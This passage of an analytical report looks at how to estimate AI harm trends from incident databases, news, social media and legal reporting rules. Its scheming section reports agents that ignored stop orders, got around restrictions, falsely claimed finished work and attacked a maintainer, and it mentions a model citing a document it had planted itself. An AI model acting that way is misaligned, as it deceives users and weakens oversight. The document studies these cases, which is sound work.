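3. Multiplying by 0.15% gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024. Adding up the months gives 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.
4. OpenAI's test results suggest how often ChatGPT's default model replied badly. Mengesha and colleagues assume 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying those rates gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

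| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the division is inverted. With the more precise harm ratio of 1.67, it should be 1.67/3, or about 0.56. Harm per conversation therefore fell by about 44%, while total harm rose by about two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the case as mitigating, with medium confidence.

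### Turning uncertainty into probabilities

None of these estimates is exact, and a modest error could move a case into a different category. Mengesha and colleagues use a simulation to show how likely this is. The analyst first gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, u. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 4 million has a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. The program draws possible true values from a log-normal distribution, in which halving and doubling are equally likely errors:

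X = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. For each set of four draws, the program calculates two trends:

exposure trend = ln(E₂ / E₁)

harm-per-exposure trend = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)

H and E are harm and exposure, and the subscripts are the two years. A positive trend means a rise. The program treats a trend between −0.05 and 0.05, a change of less than roughly 5%, as flat and counts that draw as unclassifiable. It assigns the other draws to the four categories and repeats the process many times. If an incident database gives a minimum for harm, the program excludes draws below it. This makes no practical difference in the self-harm case, because the databases list a few individual victims and the estimates are in the millions.

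Mengesha and colleagues chose factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With those inputs, exposure rises in almost every draw. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest.

The published probabilities are lower because the program makes a further adjustment. For each trend, it takes the difference between the share of draws that rise and the share that fall, so a trend that is as likely to fall as to rise scores zero. It then multiplies the two scores to get the total probability shared by the four categories. Here the exposure score is almost 1 and the other is about 0.68, which leaves roughly 32% unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

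The simulation gives about an 82% chance that conversations became safer, though a reader could easily mistake the 58.6% figure for that chance. The same draws give about an 85% chance that total harm rose. Both chances depend on uncertainty factors that the analyst chooses by judgment, because the method has no formal way to set them. Raising the factor for harm from 2 to 3 makes "unclassifiable" the most likely result, at about 49%, with "mitigating" at 39%.

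### Does the self-harm result hold up?

The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, in which the share of bad replies fell from 60% to an average of 33%. The number of users, the American share and the 0.15% figure go into both harm and exposure, so they almost cancel out when harm is divided by exposure.

Those tests used deliberately hard cases, so ChatGPT probably failed fewer than 60% of the distressed people who wrote to it in 2024. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are likely much too high.

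Mengesha and colleagues reply, correctly, that a constant bias cancels in a comparison over time. If the tests exaggerated the true failure rate tenfold in both years, the true ratio would also be 0.56. But if they exaggerated it tenfold in 2024 and fivefold in 2025, the true ratio would be 0.56 × 10/5, or about 1.1, and conversations would have become slightly more dangerous.

There are reasons to suspect some change. OpenAI trained and tested the model using the same detailed definitions of good and bad replies, which could improve its test scores more than its ordinary conversations. The calculation also assumes a constant 60% failure rate for 19 months, although the published results include no model older than GPT-4o.

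Other evidence supports the direction of the result, but not its size. Independent clinicians found a 52% drop relative to GPT-4o. Applying that drop to the 60% starting point implies a failure rate of about 29% from October 2025, instead of 8%. Estimated harm for the year then rises to roughly 5 million conversations and the ratio to about 0.7, which is still a fall. However, OpenAI recruited these clinicians, and any two of them agreed on only 71–77% of ratings.

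The rise in total harm has a different weakness, because the calculation applies OpenAI's 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, to both years. If only 0.10% of users had such conversations in 2024, exposure that year was 2.7 million, and harm grew by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.67. A rising share is quite plausible, since a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024.

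The 0.15% is hard to measure. OpenAI explains that a filter that catches enough of these rare conversations will also flag some false alarms. For example, if 0.05% of users showed signs of suicidal planning and the filter wrongly flagged another 0.10%, the measured share would be 0.15%. OpenAI gives no error range and says the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

Both estimates also treat every chatbot like ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so this assumption came to matter more. Companion services such as Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with what users tell them. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Chatbot conversations could have become safer on average without becoming safer for teenagers.

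AIID's figures offer little independent support for the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, who note that the databases point in the same direction. One of the two composite stories behind AIID's huge rise in estimated harm was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so AIID and the main calculation partly rely on the same company's evidence.

ChatGPT's default model was probably responding better by the end of 2025. Total harm probably still grew, because exposure tripled and the failure rate would have had to fall by at least two-thirds to offset that. Public data isn't enough to estimate, even roughly, how many people were harmed.

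### Where the method works better, and where it fails

The method gives its clearest result for automated vehicles, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the incident rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The simulation gives a 91% probability of "mitigating".

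The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of the calculation. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the mileage of Waymo, a robotaxi company, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone gives a rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.5 incidents per million miles, which is below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds even if the mileage estimate is fairly far off.

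Three other cases in the paper's appendix ended as unclassifiable:

**AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** An annual review of data breaches by Verizon, a telecoms company, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large firms may be noise, because different organisations contribute data each year and the size of many breached firms is unknown. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, or counts attacks that failed.

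Campaigners documented two cases of wrongful arrest after facial-recognition errors in 2024. The best available figure for how much the technology is used was about 60,000 searches over several years by seven federal agencies, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody counts them systematically. The share of cities using the technology was last surveyed in 2020, and extending that trend to 2025 gives estimates from 25% to 56%. The database matches compare 2022 with 2024, but the question is about 2024 and 2025.

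Harm from investment scams that use deepfakes probably rose in 2025, and so did exposure to them, but nobody can tell which rose faster because there is no good count of how many people the scammers approached. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI's report the year before had no section on AI. Older surveys suggest that about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer group.

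Two of the three involve deliberate attacks, where exposure is particularly hard to measure. A robotaxi company knows how far its cars drive and has good reason to publicise it, but criminals don't publish how many people they tried to cheat, and their intended victims rarely report failed scams. Mengesha and colleagues considered using all US internet users as the exposed population for scams, but that number has barely changed since 2023 and doesn't reflect how many scams each person receives. The paper's main text also mentions a classifiable case of voice-clone fraud, but the appendix doesn't include one.

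### One index for all AI incidents

A broader approach combines many indicators into an index and compares its growth with growth in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to chatbots and other recent AI systems between 2023 and 2025. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which produced the index itself.

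The incident index averages four series: relevant AIID incidents, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The companies' disclosures include banned accounts, moderation decisions and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 or in its first available year.

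By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing one by the other gives 0.196, a fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of use. Trout and colleagues conclude that AI systems seem to be getting more reliable for each use, but they describe the incident index as very noisy and list a different bias for each kind of source:

| Series | Source of bias | Likely effect on the incident index |
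|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents | Public attention brings more reports, but journalists lose interest in familiar failures | Pushes in both directions; they suspect that growing underreporting dominates |
| Company disclosures | Better detection finds more violations, and many entries are harms the company prevented | Makes incidents seem to grow faster |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on lawyers and legal theories as well as harm, and most are in the United States | Unclear |

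Suspected underreporting weakens the main conclusion that the harm rate fell. Recorded incidents equal exposure × harm rate × share recorded, so dividing by exposure leaves the harm rate multiplied by the share recorded. The 80% fall in that figure could come from a drop in either. If the share recorded halved between 2023 and 2025, the harm rate fell by about 60%. To explain the whole fall, the share recorded would have had to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large drop, so the harm rate may well have fallen, at least for the harms these sources cover.

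Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception left only the company disclosures in the incident index, which then rose to almost 146 times its starting value, partly because of missing data for 2023. So no single series is responsible for the result, but these tests can't detect a bias that affects all the series or show whether usage is a fair measure of exposure. Business spending grew 25-fold, for instance, but most of the incidents involved consumers.

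The one comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only 12.5%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, but based on these figures alone, harm per message appears to have hardly changed.

The index also weights a minor complaint the same as a death. Trout and colleagues say it shows nothing about how losses are distributed, and they think the worst incidents are getting worse. Their examples range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. An AI insurer has a commercial interest in showing that the risks are manageable, although their report also argues that AI is becoming harder to insure.

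### Estimating what the lists missed

The share of incidents that gets recorded is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because it depends on events that nobody wrote down. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to solve a similar problem when they count animals, and epidemiologists have adopted it. Mengesha and colleagues cite work on the method but don't use it.

The idea is to compare two incomplete lists. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 appear in both. List B therefore caught 60 of list A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, its 300 entries represent 30% of the total, which must be 1,000:

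estimated total = (list A × list B) / overlap = (200 × 300) / 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. List A contains 20% of all incidents and list B contains 30%. An analyst who repeated this estimate each year could see whether a rising count reflected more incidents or better recording.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists that depend on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents really happened, but the press covered only 400 of them and both lists use press reports. List A picks up 200 of the 400, or half, and list B picks up 300, or three-quarters. If they choose independently, about 150 incidents will appear on both:

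estimated total = (200 × 300) / 150 = 400

The method correctly estimates the number of incidents in the news but misses the 600 that the news never covered. The analyst would think that list B had recorded 75% of all incidents, when it had recorded 30%. Using the method on AIID and AIM would probably produce the same kind of error.

Matching mistakes can instead make the estimate too high. If the lists in the first example describe 20 of the 60 shared incidents so differently that the analyst fails to match them, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Duplicates on either list have the same effect. A second list that didn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or insurance claims, would give a more believable estimate if it covered the same kind of harm in enough detail to identify the same events.

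## What do news reports and social media posts add?

AIID and AIM both depend on journalists, so their users need to know how journalists choose stories. News articles are also worth reading because they often contain interviews and documents that don't fit into a database entry. Social media posts are faster than news articles but less reliable.

### What makes an AI failure newsworthy

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs argue in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that news coverage favours events that are novel or emotional, have a human story, or caused serious and measurable harm such as a death. They expect journalists to miss technical failures that kill nobody. For example, if a coding assistant deletes a company's files against instructions, the company may lose weeks of work, but a general reader would need a lot of background to see why it matters.

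News coverage can also fall as a subject loses its novelty. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), an early study of AIID's news reports, found that robots were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. It found that coverage of them then fell sharply, but the fall doesn't show that robots became safer.

Incident databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) wrote in a roundup of early 2026 that deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". They also want more reports in languages other than English, because many scams imitate a person or institution that only local people would trust. The same scheme can operate in a dozen countries, but English-language newspapers will probably cover it in only a few.

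### How the subjects of coverage have changed

The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took up a growing share of the coverage over time, some took up a shrinking share, and others rose and fell intermittently.

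A topic's share of events can fall while the number of events about it rises. Suppose AIM lists 1,000 events one year, 100 of them about privacy, and 2,000 the next year, 140 about privacy. The number of privacy events has risen by 40%, but their share has dropped from 10% to 7%. In AIID, according to TIME, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems named most often before 2023, and incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. That growth would have lowered the share of incidents involving cars even if cars had crashed just as often as before.

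On AIM's methodology page, the OECD describes reported events as probably only a subset of those that occur worldwide, and it does not present coverage as a measure of how common each harm is. One reason, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the working paper, is that large AI companies track incidents but keep most of their information confidential. News stories and court rulings can therefore give only a partial picture of which incidents happened and where.

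The OECD has also compared incidents with all AI news, which helps to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in AI coverage generally. At a research conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was growing but that their rate relative to all AI-related news events was stable. On AIM's website, the OECD says the share has fallen. The two statements may cover different periods. The share is a poor guide to safety because AI news also includes product launches, investments and stock prices. If incidents doubled while total AI news tripled, their share would fall by a third.

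Chen and colleagues, business students at George Washington University, looked further back, at reports from 1996 to 2024. They used a language model to turn each report into a set of numbers, grouped similar reports, and plotted them on a map where reports with similar wording lie close together. They then labelled one axis from "targeted" to "broad" incidents and the other from "digital" to "physical".

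In 2015 and 2016, reports focused mainly on racism and sexism in search algorithms, but also covered robots and self-driving cars. By 2019 journalists were writing more about systems that affect many people, such as predictive policing, and by early 2022 many reports covered biased algorithms in education, law and healthcare. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Reports about self-driving cars formed a clear cluster on the map throughout.

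Chen and colleagues warn that nobody else has reviewed or replicated their results. They also explain that a drop in reports in 2022 came from a problem with AIID's data collection, so a chart based on AIID can show a fall in news coverage that never happened. The way AIID collects articles also affects their other findings to some extent, since volunteers chose which articles to submit. The shift from robots to generative AI is too large to doubt, but the study can't show how much of it came from journalists and how much from AIID's contributors.

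### When many articles have one source

In circular reporting, several articles seem to confirm one another but are all based on the same press release, post or unnamed source. Together they count as one piece of evidence, no matter how many outlets publish them.

AIM appears to contain an example. On 1 July 2026 it listed the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), about a report by the security company Bitdefender in which 59.2% of respondents said they had experienced AI-driven social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up money or access) in the past 12 months. Seven weeks later it added the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026), which also credits Bitdefender but gives the figure as 59% of organisations. Both entries almost certainly describe the same survey.

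Neither entry describes a particular attack. The people surveyed may not have known whether an attacker used AI, and Bitdefender sells protection against such attacks. The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), a similar AIM entry, repeats a claim from a report by Flashpoint, another security company, that AI-enabled cybercrime surged by 1,500%. An analyst who searched AIM for cyberattacks would find three entries but only two sources, both security companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

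Circular sourcing can involve databases too. AIID's editors described deepfake fraud as a default business model in one of their roundups, and an article in *The Guardian* drew on that analysis in February 2026. If a contributor submitted the article to AIID, the database would be citing a source that relied on its own analysis.

Unnamed sources make it harder to spot when two news reports share a source. Readers can see that they have only one source when the second newspaper credits the first, but when it cites confirmation from "a person familiar with the matter", they can't tell whether the same person spoke to both.

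### PromptLock: a discovery that was a university prototype

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used a language model to write malicious scripts while it ran, and it could search a computer's files and decide which to copy or encrypt. In its press release, ESET called PromptLock a possible turning point in how cybercriminals operate. It also described PromptLock as a "proof of concept", meaning a demonstration that an idea works, but immediately added that the threat was "very real".

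News reports soon dropped that qualification. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". In *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, Witts (2025) wrote that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", which normally means that attackers are using it. That phrase doesn't appear in ESET's press release.

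Researchers at the engineering school of New York University (NYU) had built the code for a paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, which shows how a language model could carry out an attack from start to finish. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* quotes a university spokesperson as saying that a sample had been uploaded to VirusTotal, a site for analysing suspicious files, where ESET picked it up by mistake. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

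An analyst could have traced the story in five steps:

1. **Put the articles in date order.** The earliest are from 26 and 27 August, when ESET made its announcement.
2. **Check what each article cites.** Witts relied on ESET's thread on X, as did Paganini (2025), in *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware*. A GlobeNewswire copy of ESET's release ran on a local American newspaper's website, and another copy appeared two days later with a Dubai dateline. All of these have one origin.
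3. **Look for new reporting.** CyberScoop had asked ESET what else it knew. ESET replied that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, that a user in the United States had uploaded it, and that it knew nothing more about where it came from.
4. **Ask what the original source could know.** ESET had the code, so it could describe what PromptLock was designed to do. It had no evidence of an attacker or a victim.
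5. **Look for later statements from the people involved.** On 3 September ESET added an update to its research post, saying that the authors of the NYU paper had made contact and that their prototype "closely resembles" PromptLock.

ESET's press release also contained a clue that PromptLock might not be the work of criminals seeking payment. PromptLock's instructions to the language model included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and a criminal who wanted a ransom would be unlikely to direct it to someone else.

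ESET and NYU agree on the main point, that PromptLock was a prototype and not a criminal operation, but they still describe the episode differently. ESET maintains that its findings are valid and that the samples are the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, but ESET published its update about a week after the announcement. NYU's researchers may have contacted ESET several days before the update.

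News outlets handled corrections unevenly. Infosecurity Magazine added one to its original article, so later readers would see both accounts. Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still repeated the press release on 5 September, two days after ESET's update. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* corrected the malware's origin but wrongly reported that ESET had judged it to be functional ransomware by malicious actors, when ESET had called it a proof of concept from the start.

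AIM handled the case fairly well. Its entry, the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), is dated 2 September, credits the university and treats PromptLock as a hazard.

The correction applies only to PromptLock. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reports that criminals were already using AI in extortion, and Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to develop several kinds of ransomware. An analyst should remove PromptLock from a list of criminal attacks but has no reason to conclude that such attacks don't happen.

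### Publishing what companies would not

News reports are most valuable when they reveal something that the people or companies involved would have kept quiet. A journalist can talk to a former employee or a victim, obtain an internal document, and publish without the company's permission. Reports are least valuable when they repeat an announcement, as outlets did with PromptLock.

Companies sometimes disclose failures themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to report its models' misbehaviour more systematically and disclosed six incidents that it had not previously made public. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that none had significant consequences and that at least two dated from May. In one, a model put a document on the internet and cited it as a source for its own answer. The announcement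 followed more serious incidents at OpenAI that had gradually come to light since July.

OpenAI's new policy covers cases in which nobody was harmed, cases that journalists would rarely hear about or report. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and when to publish, and the public learned of the cases from May only after about four months. Press coverage provides some check on those decisions.

Revelations of this kind are also hard to verify because they often depend on an unnamed person or a document only the reporter has seen. They are more credible when the outlet publishes the document or a second witness agrees to be named. If the company disputes a story's tone but not the events, the events probably took place.

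### Social media as a faster source

The main advantage of social media is speed. The European Union's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, but analysts could find one within minutes by searching public posts. When Replit's AI coding agent misbehaved, the first report appeared on X, and the attention forced the company to update the agent. False reports can also spread quickly on X, as ESET's claims about PromptLock did.

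Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tested whether posts on X could support regular monitoring. They looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those of its developers or users. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. They chose real conversations partly because models may behave differently in laboratory tests.

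They searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts, which they narrowed down in three stages:

1. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions told it to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained.
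2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
3. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 separate incidents.

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are the posts that passed a deliberately loose filter. Fewer than one in 200 contained evidence good enough to count.

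| Score | What the post must show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Little or no evidence, or an innocent explanation is still plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | A clear transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
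| 7 | Evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, with either significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous and verifiable evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified. The only case that scored 8 involved an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. This case is unusually well supported because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for such a post.

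To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined rating. Averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual errors and makes the result easier to match, so the higher score doesn't quite show that the model is more reliable than a person. The researchers also chose Opus 4.6 because it did best on these 52 posts, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

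### Did scheming become more common?

The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts on the subject. Both periods compared were 32 days long.

| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

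The comparison controls for how much people on X were talking about AI misbehaviour. If incidents had grown only as fast as posts on the subject, there would have been about 110 in the last period, but there were almost three times as many. According to statistical tests, ordinary day-to-day variation is also very unlikely to explain the increase.

But neither check controls for how much people used AI agents, which can act on a computer and so have more chances to do damage than chatbots. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out in November 2025, and several companies released models designed for agents during the study. If people gave agents three times as many tasks by the end of the study and were 1.7 times as likely to post about each failure, recorded incidents would rise about fivefold even if the rate of harm per task stayed the same.

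The people posting may have changed too. Programmers are more likely than casual users to notice that an agent has exceeded its permissions, and to have a log proving it. If more of them joined the discussion, or learned that posts with logs get more attention, a larger share of posts would score 5 or above. The 1.7-fold benchmark would barely reflect this, because it mostly measures growth in jokes, vague complaints and weak claims, and more than 99% of the posts in it did not qualify as incidents.

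Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use and changes in reporting could explain the rise. Their data can't show how often models scheme, because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place without a problem. The study also covers only X, where technology workers are over-represented, and many professionals can't share what happens at work. Still, the results show that agents in ordinary use have ignored instructions to stop, got around restrictions and told users that they had finished work they hadn't done. AIID recorded only a small fraction of these incidents.

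It's often unclear whether an agent was scheming or incompetent. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. It may well have misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to a deliberate strategy, although most of the harm in their data was minor or easy to reverse.

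### Share links and screenshots

The evidence in the posts is either a share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own website, or a screenshot, which is only a picture of the conversation.

Share links are the stronger evidence that a chatbot produced the words. Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that users can't doctor them, and they usually show much more of the conversation, so a reader can check, for instance, whether the user had asked the chatbot to play a villain. But a genuine conversation can mislead if the user described the background falsely, or if an ordinary mistake looks like deception.

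Screenshots are easy to fake or crop. One in the study appears to show Claude hiding its reasoning from a second model meant to summarise it. That would be an important finding, but the researchers couldn't verify the image. They still need screenshots, because agents often work in programming tools that have no share links. The incidents that could do the most damage therefore often have the weaker kind of evidence.

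The researchers used a scoring model to try to filter out jokes, promotions and implausible images, but they didn't routinely contact the people who wrote the posts. They suggest doing so when the stakes justify it. An analyst could ask for the full log and for evidence from outside the conversation, such as the deleted files or a record of the agent's changes. A screenshot of the agent confessing is much less useful, because chatbots often agree with whatever a user accuses them of.

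## What do legal reports, court records and standards add?

News stories and posted conversations show only the AI failures that journalists and users choose to share. If the law requires a company to report every serious failure, including embarrassing ones, its filings can come closer to a full count than news stories do. But the requirement covers only what the law defines as a serious failure, and companies have good reason to read that definition narrowly.

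Data-breach laws show how much a definition can matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries, cites research on US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Vague rules cause similar trouble. When the US road-safety regulator asked car manufacturers for documents on safety defects, some denied that there was a defect or that it affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault.

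### Who has to report, and who can read the reports

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires some AI developers to report incidents. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that the EU considers powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones.

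| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not the reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not the reports |
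| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Annual reports by a state office |

The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

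- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The wording resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but the threshold is higher, and a near miss doesn't count.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of laws protecting individuals. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule could preserve evidence that nobody outside the company would otherwise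 get to examine.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026), but amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73's reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it will apply to little before those dates. In July 2026 the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems. If few reports arrive in 2026 and 2027, analysts will therefore be able to infer almost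 nothing from that about how many incidents occurred.

The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents that November. The amendments also changed who receives some Article 73 reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

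SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An incident database would probably miss the earlier example of a lender whose credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes. Article 73 would require the model's provider to report it if the scoring broke EU law on fundamental rights, even without press coverage. But the provider would have to notice the pattern first, and the lender may be the one with the records. Article 73 generally wouldn't cover the other example, a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because consumer chatbots aren't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A death might still have to be reported under Article 55, but it would normally fall outside SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and loss of control.

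Outsiders will see little of this directly, because EU officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The AI Office must publish its enforcement decisions, with the company's name and any penalty, so the public may hear about an incident only if it leads to an enforcement decision.

### Crash reports: a mandatory record that anyone can read

The best example of a public record is the set of crash reports collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. It publishes the reports as a spreadsheet, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential, including the description of the crash.

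These reports have three advantages over news counts. They include minor collisions, which newspapers rarely cover. They record the same details each time, so an analyst can separate robotaxis from driver-assistance systems, or injuries from minor damage. And a low count is some evidence that few reportable crashes occurred, because hiding one is illegal. With mileage from another source, the analyst can calculate a crash rate, as Mengesha and colleagues did.

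Analysts have to remove duplicate rows from the spreadsheet before counting crashes, because a manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, and companies file updated versions of their reports. Comparing companies is also risky, because a manufacturer whose cars send back data automatically will learn of crashes that a rival hears about only if the driver complains.

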